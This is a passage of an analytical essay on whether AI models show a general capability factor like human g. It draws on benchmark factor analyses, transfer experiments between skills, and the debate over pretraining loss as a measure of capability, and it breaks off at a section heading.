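Davidson doesn't explain how he combined these into his overall estimate of 4. A weighted average of the five rows with numbers, counting "more than 5" as 5, comes to 4.2. Without the two rows about brains, it would be 5. So the brain evidence probably lowers his estimate by a little under one order of magnitude.

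The reviewer objects to any averaging. If each line of evidence gives only a minimum, the estimate should use the largest one. Someone who knows that a mountain is at least 2,000 metres high and also at least 5,000 metres high concludes that it is at least 5,000, not about 3,500. On this view the brain evidence doesn't affect the estimate, because the evidence from AI already gives a higher minimum.

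The figure of 5 is also uncertain. Davidson started with the 4 to 5 orders of magnitude between the easiest and hardest language benchmarks, and cut this to 3 because he expected training methods to improve. He then added 2 because researchers choose benchmarks that challenge current models, so the benchmarks are more alike in difficulty than real jobs are. Both adjustments are guesses, but they at least concern differences between tasks for machines, which is what the gap measures.

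### What has changed since 2023

All of these figures date from 2023 or earlier, and the publisher now warns that some of the content may be outdated. In his June 2023 summary, Davidson combines the human and animal evidence into a single figure of about 2 orders of magnitude.

Later work has revised estimates of the speed of progress much more than estimates of the width of the gap. In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's model with data from the research group Epoch AI, and Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes the results. Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it had grown 10.7-fold a year. Most of the error came from algorithms, which were improving about threefold a year instead of by the 30% he had expected. With the corrected numbers, the model's date for AI that can do all cognitive tasks moves from 2043 to 2030.

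Growth of 10.7-fold a year is slightly more than one order of magnitude. If that pace held, a gap of 4 orders of magnitude would take just under 4 years to cross, and a gap of 2 would take just under 2, even without further acceleration from AI doing research. In Davidson's simplest calculation, the same gaps took about 8 years and 2 to 3 years. The dispute over brain size therefore affects the timeline less than it did in 2023.

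## Whether AI models show a general factor

If machine competence depends on something like g, as premise 4 says, AI models that do well on one benchmark should tend to do well on others. Since 2023, researchers have tested this by treating each model as a person and each benchmark as one test in a battery. They have mostly found a positive manifold and a large general factor, often larger than the one in people. But AI models are an unusual population, and the size of the factor depends heavily on which models and benchmarks are included.

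### The first studies

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks, including school maths, summarising news articles and predicting the next word of a text. Most correlations between tasks were positive, and the average was 0.56. A method that weighs fit against simplicity favoured three factors over one: comprehension (33% of the variance), next-word prediction (31%) and reasoning (17%). These factors correlated at 0.22 to 0.51, so a general factor could sit above them, as g sits above verbal and spatial ability in people.

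Larger models did better on all three factors. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at next-word prediction, an early sign that a change to a model can help one ability and harm another.

The sample was too small for firm conclusions. Even the three-factor model fitted poorly, with a fit index of 0.70, below the usual minimum of 0.90. Of the 29 AI models, 17 came from two companies, OpenAI and Cohere, which had each released similar models in several sizes.

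Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, collected 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-copies, leaving 591. The average correlation between 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and maths was 0.73, compared with the 0.45 to 0.50 they give for human tests. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. Models with more parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, tended to score higher on this factor, though with diminishing returns.

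Ilić and Gignac called this factor "artificial general ability" because they weren't sure it should be called "intelligence". It might only reflect achievement, meaning what a model has already learned. A model that had learned from a huge amount of text could do well on all 12 tests and still be poor at problems unlike any in that text. The correlations can't show whether the factor reflects achievement or intelligence, because learning more and reasoning better would both raise all the scores together.

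### Wider batteries and newer models

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* found a general factor that accounted for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. All ten had high loadings on this factor, ranging from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, to 0.94 for the science questions in GPQA.

The same researchers also adapted three tests from clinical psychology, hoping to measure more basic abilities than standard benchmarks do. One uses Raven's matrices. In another, the model searches boxes for hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes it could already have ruled out. The third is a card-sorting game whose rule changes without warning. Across ten models, the overall score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average score on 11 standard benchmarks. So the general factor isn't confined to the benchmarks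 developers usually compete on.

But the image version of Raven's matrices correlated with the benchmark average at only 0.09. The open-weight model Qwen3-VL solved 49% of these puzzles, Gemini 3 Pro 40% and GPT-5 28%. People average 81%. Among the six models with scores on both, the image puzzles correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI 2, another set of abstract puzzles. The 0.09 comes from only ten models, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, and the result doesn't show that visual reasoning is separate from the general factor. It is still a reason to doubt that a factor calculated mostly from text questions covers visual tasks.

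Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers a wider range of skills. It analyses the data behind an index of 39 benchmarks, some of which involve operating a computer or answering questions about videos. The first component accounted for about half the variance, and all its weights were positive. The second component was barely larger than random data would produce. Models that scored high on it were relatively good at operating computers and relatively bad at visual questions and the hardest maths. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the bottom five all came from OpenAI.

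Half is a low share compared with the other studies, probably in part because the benchmarks are so varied. The figure also depends on estimates, since Epoch AI filled in missing scores using the five most similar models. With this many benchmarks, a share of one half corresponds to an average correlation of just under 0.5. When Epoch AI compared pairs of benchmarks using only models that had taken both, the median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as maths or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. People's scores also tend to correlate more strongly on tests of the same kind, which psychologists describe with group factors.

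Davidson's gap concerns paid work, so the most relevant benchmarks are those that imitate it. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) examined 12 benchmarks as they stood in July 2026, including four that simulate professional assignments or multi-step work with software tools. The sample was 96 model configurations, each a model at one setting of reasoning effort. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the first component accounted for 79% of the variance. The four work benchmarks did not form a separate factor under a rule Zhu had set in advance.

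Zhu then tried to predict each model's score on a work benchmark from its scores on the other 11. A simple average of those scores explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. This small advantage was larger than chance would explain, but it disappeared with prediction methods based on decision trees. So one number accounts for most of the variation between models on these imitations of paid work, which is fairly good evidence for premise 4.

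In the largest study, *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analyzed more than 4,000 open models' answers to individual questions from six benchmarks. They compared several factor structures and preferred one with a general factor and a narrower factor for each benchmark. A single factor predicted held-back answers nearly as well, scoring 0.90 against 0.95 for the preferred structure, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. The general factor rose reliably with model size, while most of the narrower factors hardly changed.

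The narrower factors don't correspond neatly to named skills. When Hardy and colleagues assigned questions to benchmarks at random, some of their more flexible factor structures still fitted well. The number of factors also varies with the method. Zhu used a strict rule and found one factor, while Maimon and colleagues used more lenient rules and found eight in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks.

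In his Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analysed the scores of open models on a collection of difficult reasoning tasks and concluded that the dominant factor was largely a proxy for model size. He built an alternative statistical model in which size affects several capabilities, and these produce the scores with some measurement error. It fitted the scores better, after allowing for its complexity, and no dominant factor remained.

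Ilić and Gignac found a general factor in AI models that correlates with the number of parameters at about 0.6. No physical trait predicts human intelligence as strongly. Brain size correlates with IQ at about 0.24.

### Why the human figure is a poor comparison

| Study | What the share measures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | General factor, all variance | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | General factor, all variance | 75% |
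| Epoch AI | First component, all variance | about 50% |
| Krakauer | First component, all variance | 90% |
| Zhu | First component, all variance | 79% |
| Zhu | First of three factors, shared variance only | 75% |
| Kearns | Single factor, shared variance only | 72% |

The usual figure for people, 40 to 60%, is the percentage of all the variance in test scores that g accounts for. Some of these AI figures are percentages of only the shared variance, which leaves out whatever is specific to one test, so they are naturally higher. They don't by themselves show that AI abilities are more unified than human ones. In the earlier worked example with four human tests, g accounted for 57.5% of all the variance and 100% of the shared variance.

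Krakauer's 90% comes from 19 models and only five benchmarks, and the first component explains a larger share of the variance when there are few tests. For five human tests that correlated at 0.45 to 0.50, it would explain 56 to 60%. That is still far below 90%, but much of the gap probably comes from how widely the models differ in ability.

Suppose developers release four weak models and, a few years later, four strong ones:

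| | Coding | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Old model 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Old model 2 | 20 | 30 |
| Old model 3 | 30 | 20 |
| Old model 4 | 30 | 30 |
| New model 1 | 70 | 70 |
| New model 2 | 70 | 80 |
| New model 3 | 80 | 70 |
| New model 4 | 80 | 80 |

The correlation between coding and translation is 0 among the old models and also among the new ones. But across all eight models, the difference between generations adds 25² = 625 to the variance of each skill and to their covariance, while differences within a generation add 5² = 25 to each variance. The correlation is therefore 625/650 = 0.96, and the first component accounts for 98% of the variance. This could arise even if developers improved the two skills through entirely separate work.

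Real samples have this problem. In Krakauer's data, release date alone accounts for 47% to 72% of the variance in scores on each benchmark. Epoch AI gives the example of METR Time Horizons, which measures the length of tasks models can complete and has results for models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models that far apart rank in the same order on almost any test. By contrast, Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so other benchmarks may rank some of those models differently.

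Comparing only similar models can mislead in the opposite direction, by hiding a general factor. Suppose one capacity affects both coding and translation and has a variance of 4 across all models, while each skill also has an independent specific part with a variance of 1. The two skills then correlate at 4/5 = 0.8. Among the best models alone, the variance of the capacity might be only 0.5, and the correlation would fall to 0.5/1.5 = 0.33, even though the capacity still affects both skills in the same way.

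A large number of models may also contain much less information than its size suggests. Hardy and colleagues note that many entries on the leaderboard they used are modified or combined versions of a few base models. Testing 600 close variants of three base models is rather like testing three people 200 times each. Even if two skills were unrelated, their correlation across three independent models would exceed 0.5 a third of the time by chance, and adding near-copies would make that correlation look much more certain than it was.

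The choice of benchmarks matters too. Researchers tend to build tests that current models can partly do, mostly with answers that are easy to mark. A test that every model fails drops out of the analysis, like the vocabulary test for pocket calculators. Some batteries include several tests of the same kind. Ilić and Gignac took several of their 12 tests from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exams, so a model that handled that format well had an advantage on all of them.

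A benchmark is saturated when models approach a perfect score on it. Its correlations with other tests then weaken, as they do when able people take easy tests. The few remaining differences between models may come from chance or from mistakes in the answer key.

Test questions can also leak into training data. Kearns cites studies in which rewording a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, considerably altered models' scores, which suggests that some models had partly memorised the questions. Such leaks could strengthen or weaken the general factor. If a developer's training data included questions from many benchmarks, its model's scores would all rise together, but a leak from one benchmark would raise only that score and weaken its correlation with the rest.

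### Whether the factor is weakening

Krakauer sorted his models by release date and calculated the first component separately for each period, using four benchmarks:

| Release period | Models | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to December 2025 | 4 | 64% |

He thinks the general factor was strongest while every company was training larger versions of much the same design, and weakened as companies began to specialise. The newest group includes models that reason at length before answering, and these do especially well at difficult maths and science.

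Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to support a conclusion about the newest group. When he scrambled the scores of seven models on four benchmarks to remove any real connection, about one scramble in twenty still gave a first component that explained 64% or more of the variance. Chance produces such figures even more easily with four models. A figure of 64% would also not be low by human standards, since four human tests that correlated at 0.45 to 0.50 would give 59 to 63%.

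The drop between the two middle periods is better evidence. With GPQA added as a fifth benchmark and seven models in each period, the share fell from 92% to 77%. Krakauer argues that time can't explain this, because the models within each period are close in date. But models released close together can still differ greatly in ability. The earlier period includes Llama 2 70B Chat, the weakest of his 19 models, and GPT-4, which is more than halfway up his scale from weakest to strongest. Between the two periods, the average benchmark score rose from 59% to 80%, which left less room for models to differ. A narrower range of ability and partly saturated tests could therefore have produced some or all of the drop without any specialisation.

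Krakauer also argues that, apart from the general factor, skills trade off against one another. After he removed the first component from the five benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. But arithmetic alone almost guarantees that average. Because the component weights the five benchmarks nearly equally, the remainders of each model's five scores must add up to about zero. A model that scores above expectation on one benchmark must therefore score below it on the others combined. If the remainders vary about equally, their average correlation must be close to −1/4, whether or not the skills trade off.

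Among the pairs that stayed positive, competition maths and hard science questions correlated at 0.59, and school maths and programming at 0.53. These correlations suggest two narrower group factors, although some details changed between periods.

### What survives the corrections

Researchers can remove the effect of release date or model size by predicting each score from that variable, then analysing only the differences between predicted and actual scores.

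| Study | Correction | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer, first component | Release date | 90% | 77% |
| Krakauer, average correlation | Release date | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Kearns, average correlation | Model size | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Zhu, share of shared variance | Release date | 75% | 60% |
| Zhu, share of shared variance | One entry per base model | 75% | 90% |

The general factor shrinks when researchers correct for date or size, but it doesn't disappear. All ten of Krakauer's correlations stayed positive, and his first component was also larger than chance would explain within each of the two middle periods. Zhu estimated a drop of about 15 points, but that estimate is uncertain, ranging from a fall of 33 points to a rise of 5.

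Removing related models had less predictable effects. In Zhu's data it made the factor larger, perhaps because extra reasoning effort helps much more on some benchmarks than on others, so including one model at several settings had made scores more uneven across benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac got very similar results from 2,415 models and from the 591 that remained after stricter removal of near-copies. Duplicates make a sample look more informative than it is, but they don't seem to create the factor.

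The corrections for date and size may also remove too much. Zhu points out that later models are better, so adjusting for release date removes real progress along with anything misleading. Similarly, if a larger model is better at everything because it has more of some general capacity, adjusting for size removes that capacity too. Kearns's finding that the dominant factor largely tracks size is a serious problem for measuring reasoning ability, but much less of one for forecasting, because premise 4 allows computation itself to serve as g.

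None of these adjustments addresses the choice of benchmarks or leaked questions, so the evidence is strongest for text-based tasks with easily checked answers. On those tasks, models that are better at one tend to be better at others, even after allowing for age or size. The average correlation of 0.48 that remains in Kearns's data is about the same as the average between human tests. The comparison is loose because his tasks all came from one collection of reasoning puzzles, but it does not support the idea that AI abilities are far more unified than human ones.

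Models that differ mainly in their final training are the nearest equivalent to individuals of one species, and they show more of a trade-off between abilities. Hardy and colleagues found that, with size held constant, models set up to follow instructions scored much higher on the factor specific to following instructions. They also tended to score lower on the factor specific to a test of informal reasoning, though less consistently.

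## Why AI models' scores rise together

A positive manifold among AI models isn't enough for premise 4, which also depends on what causes the manifold. Epoch AI describes two worlds that could produce the benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, and all a developer can do is raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving each one takes unrelated work. Developers do all of that work at once because customers want a model that can do everything.

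The history of AI has examples of both. The specialised Go programs fit the contingent world. A few years later, language models trained only to predict the next word of uncurated web text overtook specialised programs at one language task after another.

### Why the scores look the same in both worlds

A rich company's model could beat a poor company's at coding, law and translation for either of two reasons. In the deep world, the rich company's money improves a single ability that all three tasks depend on. In the contingent world, it pays for separate coding, law and translation teams. Both would produce high correlations and a large first component, so a researcher who has only the scores can't tell which explanation is right. Correcting for release date doesn't help much, because companies with very different budgets release models in the same month. Human test scores have the same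 limitation, since mutualism and sampling can both produce g without a single underlying capacity.

But an experimenter can do something to a model that nobody can do to a person. She can copy it exactly, train one copy on a single skill, and compare the two copies on everything else. The result can be put as a ratio:

transfer = gain on an untrained skill / gain on the trained skill

If both tests use the same scale, transfer is 1 in a purely deep world and 0 in a purely contingent one. When people trained their working memory, transfer to reasoning and school skills was less than 1/8.

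### Training one skill and testing the others

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers train it further in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce worked solutions that people or other models wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, a program marks them, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Reinforcement learning suits maths and programming best, because a program can check the answers.

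Yang Chen and colleagues at the chipmaker Nvidia gave two open models reinforcement learning on maths problems alone, and then tested them on programming as well. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports these gains, in percentage points:

| Model size | Contest maths (AIME 2025) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 14.6 | 6.8 | 0.47 |
| 14 billion parameters | 17.2 | 5.8 | 0.34 |

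This is far more transfer than the human studies found. The ratios are rough, since a point on a maths contest isn't the same amount of skill as a point on a programming test. Maths and programming are also unusually similar, because both depend on long chains of exact steps. The maths training didn't produce all the possible gains in programming, since programming scores rose further when the researchers then trained the models on programming alone.

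In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Maggie Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 open models that developers had tuned for reasoning. The tests covered maths, scientific questions, planning, programming and instruction-following. Most of the models that had become good at maths improved little in other areas. Because those models differed in many ways, the researchers then compared copies of a single model, Qwen3-14B, all trained only on maths. The copies trained by reinforcement learning also improved in other subjects, while those trained on worked examples often got worse at things they could do before.

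Huan and colleagues also compared the copies' internal representations and word choices. Fine-tuning on examples had shifted both much further than reinforcement learning had, probably because copying someone else's solutions pulls a model away from what it already does, whereas reinforcement learning selects among things the model was already likely to write.

The same difference appears when only the rules of a task change. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Tianzhe Chu and colleagues taught a model a card game in which it had to combine four cards to make 24, with jacks, queens and kings all counting as 10. They then tested it with those cards counting as 11, 12 and 13. In a second task, they taught the model to navigate streets with instructions such as "north" and tested it with "left" and "right".

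| Success under the changed rules | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After fine-tuning on examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Navigation | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |

The fine-tuned model had learned to answer in compass directions and could do almost nothing else. Reinforcement learning did much better, but a 3.5-point gain on a slightly changed card game is little evidence of deep general ability.

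In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues (2025) collected 92,000 problems with checkable answers in six areas, and trained models on one area or on a mixture. The models improved readily at maths, programming and science when trained on other areas. They improved meaningfully at logic puzzles, simulation (working out what a program or process will do) and questions about tables only when trained on those areas themselves. The researchers point out that the first three areas are common in the text models first learn from, while the last three are rare.

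Reinforcement learning may partly bring out skills that a model already has. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues trained a maths version of Qwen2.5 with random rewards, and its score on a standard maths test still rose by about 21 points, compared with about 29 when they rewarded correct answers. Other families of models gained little or nothing from random rewards. Much of the research on transfer uses Qwen models, so some of what looks like one skill improving another may be the model adopting a style of answering that helps across tasks.

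These results don't fully fit either world. Training on one subject does help with others, which shouldn't happen if the abilities were completely separate, but it helps less with more distant subjects and can do harm with the wrong training method. All of these models are also small by 2026 standards, and transfer might well be stronger in larger ones.

### What developers buy, and tests they didn't train for

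AI companies' spending offers some evidence about transfer. Epoch AI notes that developers invest heavily in specialised data, including reinforcement-learning environments for particular industries. An environment is a simulated workplace or problem set in which a model can practise and a program marks the results. Anthropic alone runs thousands of them, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press.

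If practising maths made a model equally good at accountancy, developers would have little reason to pay for accountancy environments, because maths problems are plentiful and cost almost nothing to mark. Developers' spending on such environments is therefore some evidence for the contingent world, but it isn't conclusive. In a competitive market, a few extra points at accountancy may be worth the price even if most of the skill came from maths practice. Epoch AI also allows that developers might be buying these environments even if reinforcement learning generalises very well.

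The second component in Epoch AI's benchmark data is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Anthropic had concentrated on models that write software and operate computers, and those models were not exceptional at advanced maths. In the deep world, that concentration should have improved them at everything, including maths. The models at the Claude end of the scale date from 2024 and 2025, so the pattern is little evidence of what later versions can do. A later improvement in maths wouldn't settle the question either, because Anthropic could have worked on maths directly.

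Epoch AI suggests a cleaner test, which is to find a benchmark for something unusual that no model has trained on and see whether its scores follow general capability. The clinical tests that researchers adapted for language models come fairly close, since probably few developers were training for them. Overall scores on those tests did follow scores on the usual benchmarks, which favours the deep world, but the image puzzles may have been an exception and the sample was only ten models.

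Outsiders can't easily tell what counts as unusual for a model because they don't know what was in its training data. Publicity is also misleading, because new benchmarks get attention when the top models fail them, while unusual tests on which the models do as well as expected get little.

### One predictor, many skills

The case for the deep world rests mostly on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how developers measure the model's success. They show the model text it hasn't seen and look up the probability it gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. They then average the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. The result is the pretraining loss, also known as log-perplexity, and a lower loss means better prediction. A model that gave every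 correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and one that gave them all 60% would have a loss of 0.51.

Language models learn to predict text on nearly every subject. Being able to do physics helps a model predict the last line of a physics solution, and following the game helps it predict chess commentary. Adding compute and data lowers the error on all of this text together, without separate teams working on physics or chess. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, takes a strong version of this view in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that modern AI's techniques for particular capabilities mostly harness the intelligence of one trained predictor, even though from afar the field looks like a collection of such techniques.

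The loss is an average, though, so it can fall in more than one way. Suppose a collection of text is nine tenths ordinary prose and one tenth maths, and the loss on each is 1.0. The overall loss falls to 0.9 if the model gets a little better at predicting both, but also if it gets no better at prose and learns to predict the maths perfectly. Only the first kind of improvement would raise many skills together.

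Real models seem to be closer to the first case. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the losses of the base models behind 19 open reasoning models on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection. The three losses correlated strongly. Losses on individual datasets also correlated, though not always as strongly. The models ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and such a wide range inflates correlations between losses, as it does between benchmark scores.

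Scott Alexander made the argument from scale in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned the Bitter Lesson* (2023). The "bitter lesson" is AI researcher Richard Sutton's phrase for how general methods that use more computation keep beating methods that people carefully design for one problem. Alexander argues that someone can talk about intelligence without believing in a mysterious essence, because the same inputs of computation and data make systems better at very many things.

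A user on the forum LessWrong objected that people have a g because they are all built alike. Nearly everybody has working vision, a long-term memory and a grasp of language, so people differ in how well these parts work rather than in which parts they have. AI systems need not share a design. The user imagined a "football quotient" measured by a written test and a practical one. GPT-4 would come near the top on the written test but couldn't enter the practical, while the reverse might be true of a trained monkey. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether GPT-3 is smarter than a self-driving car.

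The commenter who proposed computation as the machine equivalent of g thought the reply was looking at the brain on the wrong scale. The commenter argued that a brain uses much the same kind of neuron throughout, and that neuron quality varies from person to person. That would explain why g correlates even with reaction speed and shooting accuracy.

The reply was right about GPT-3 and the car, but its objection is somewhat weaker now. Most models in the benchmark studies are now large language models of broadly similar design, trained on much of the same text. By the reply's own reasoning, such a population should have a general factor. That factor holds only for systems built this way and only for tasks they can attempt, so part of the objection remains.

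### The dispute over a single yardstick

If a single predictor underlies all of a model's abilities, its loss should track what the model can do. In November 2026, Pachocki proposed that AI companies base shared safety limits on this loss, and published OpenAI's own figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

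Zvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later. OpenAI's models improved enormously in that time, so almost all of the progress must have come from later stages of training and from the shift to models that reason at length before answering. He gives some reasons to doubt the measurements, including the small amount of test data and a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens.

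Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, made this the centre of his reply. As Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out, pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures he used, which come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score for many benchmarks:

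| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss stayed the same. GPT-4.5 was clearly the best predictor of the four but ranked only third in capability. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss sets a lower limit on its capabilities but no upper limit.

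A model can be capable without having low loss. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite, because it gives zero probability to a letter that does occur, but it could still be brilliant at everything else.

In 2026, capability again rose as loss fell. 机器之心's account gives both figures for seven Claude models from that year, three of them unreleased. Their losses fell from 0.250 to 0.225 while their scores rose from 169.9 to 186.3, and the correlation between the two works out to −0.95. But nearly every kind of training was presumably improving over those months, so the release-date problem applies here too.

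Ivanov tried to separate the effect of better prediction from that of other improvements. Base-model loss and release date together accounted for 90% of the variance in his 19 models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models as a group were improving by 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress (somewhere between 35% and 75%) came from something other than better prediction. He isn't sure the result applies to the leading companies' closed models.

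METR's researchers found that OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster in 2026, but capability scores didn't speed up as much. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR has since hypothesized that models differ in how well they use long outputs. Under this hypothesis, a model could be excellent at predicting the next token and still gain little from a long chain of reasoning.

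So the machine general factor has at least two sources, prediction and what developers build on top of it. Kaplan's figures don't show whether the second source is deep or contingent. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 might come from one broad skill of reasoning step by step, which would be deep, or from many separately trained skills, which would be contingent. A combined index can't distinguish the two, and the small transfer experiments suggest some of each.

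### What spreads without further investment

In the deep world, improving a model at anything improves it at everything, including tasks nobody thought about. In the contingent world, Epoch AI writes, every percentage point on every benchmark "must be paid for". Models would still get better across the board, but only while revenue and investment keep growing fast enough to cover the cost. Epoch AI borrows the writer Steve Newman's question of how far developers can get by "simply putting an insane number of things in distribution". A task is in distribution if it closely resembles something in the training data.

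Even modest transfer changes the bill a great deal. Suppose there are 100 skills, and one round of training raises one of them by 10 points and each of the others by 10 points times the transfer. To raise the average by 50 points, a developer needs:

| Transfer to every other skill | Rounds of training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 500 |
| 0.1 | 46 |
| 0.4 | 12 |
| 1 | 5 |

A transfer of 0.1 removes nine tenths of the work, even though it would look like failure in any single experiment. However, the table overstates the benefit because it assumes that transfer reaches every skill equally. If a transfer of 0.4 reached only nine closely related skills, the developer would need about 109 rounds instead of 12. Cheng and colleagues' results look more like this limited transfer.

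Premise 4 holds up in the form that the weaker version of the argument needs, because something close to effective compute does raise many abilities at once, at least for skills that are well represented in text. It has to be effective compute, since Kaplan and a colleague say that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP and that better algorithms account for most of the progress. The premise is less well supported as a claim about a single capacity inside the model, because developers can raise capability scores a lot without improving prediction, and they still seem to need specialised training to do it.

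Davidson's gap could be narrow even in the contingent world, because his definition gives organisations a year to put AI to work on a task, which leaves time for some targeted training. The gap would be wide only if there were more unrelated skills than developers could train in that time, or if some of them were hard to train. Yudkowsky, in a reaction to OpenAI's chart that Zvi quotes, said nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. Even a forecaster who knew next year's loss exactly would have to guess which jobs AI could do at that level.

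## How uneven AI competence is

Judged by human standards, AI models in late 2026 were plainly better at some kinds of mental work than at others. They should have been about equally good at each if competence spreads across tasks together, as the argument from g concludes. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. In the same month, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) reported that models from several companies had failed to say how many coffee mugs in a picture had no steam rising from them.

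A strong general factor is compatible with this unevenness, because correlations between tasks don't depend on which tasks are hard for every model. Premise 5 is more vulnerable to it, because it requires the weak areas to be only slightly behind the strong ones.

### Models on a human test

*A Definition of AGI* comes closest to giving a machine a full IQ battery. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and awards up to 10 points for each of ten abilities based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll hierarchy:

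| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Reasoning, mathematics and hearing account for 19 of the 30 points gained between GPT-4 and GPT-5, while scores for three abilities did not improve. A person with GPT-5's profile would get full marks in mathematics but not remember yesterday's conversation, which would be a sign of brain damage. Newer models would presumably score higher, but in August 2026 the website of *A Definition of AGI* still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

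The table makes GPT-5's abilities look more even than they are, because no ability can score more than 10 points. A model that proved the Riemann hypothesis would get the same 10 for mathematics as one that could do school calculus. The human standard is also an ideal, since a score of 100 requires mastery of everything on the list. Most adults would fall short somewhere, though few would score 10 on some abilities and 0 on another.

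### Whether the list suits a machine

The Cattell–Horn–Carroll hierarchy is based on differences between people, so it can leave out abilities that everybody has but a machine may lack. Hendrycks and colleagues partly allow for this. For example, 4 of their 10 points for memory retrieval are for not making facts up, which IQ tests rarely need to check in people. Both models scored 0 out of 4.

The weights are harder to defend. Drawing circles quickly with a mouse earns one point, the same as planning. GPT-5 reads and writes far faster than any person, but it scores only 3 for speed because most of the speed tests involve images, sounds or a pointer. Hendrycks and his colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable, and recommend reporting the whole profile along with the total.

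A machine may also do a job without the ability that a person would use for it. Developers make up for a model's missing long-term memory by giving it an enormous amount of text at once, and for its unreliable recall by letting it look things up. *A Definition of AGI* calls these workarounds "capability contortions" and argues that they create an illusion of generality. It says that long inputs can't replace memory on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

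That was too pessimistic, at least about tasks that take days. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article in the Chinese business press, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can work on its own for several days on tasks that span different occupations. But the article also describes a limit that fits the diagnosis. The model develops useful shorthand for an unfamiliar problem but loses it when the task ends, so it can't build on that shorthand next time.

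The test's main drawback for Davidson's question is that it leaves out most of what people are paid to do. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their score doesn't directly predict automation. A forecaster can use a profile of basic abilities to suggest why a model fails at a job, but not to work out how many jobs the model can do.

### Easy questions

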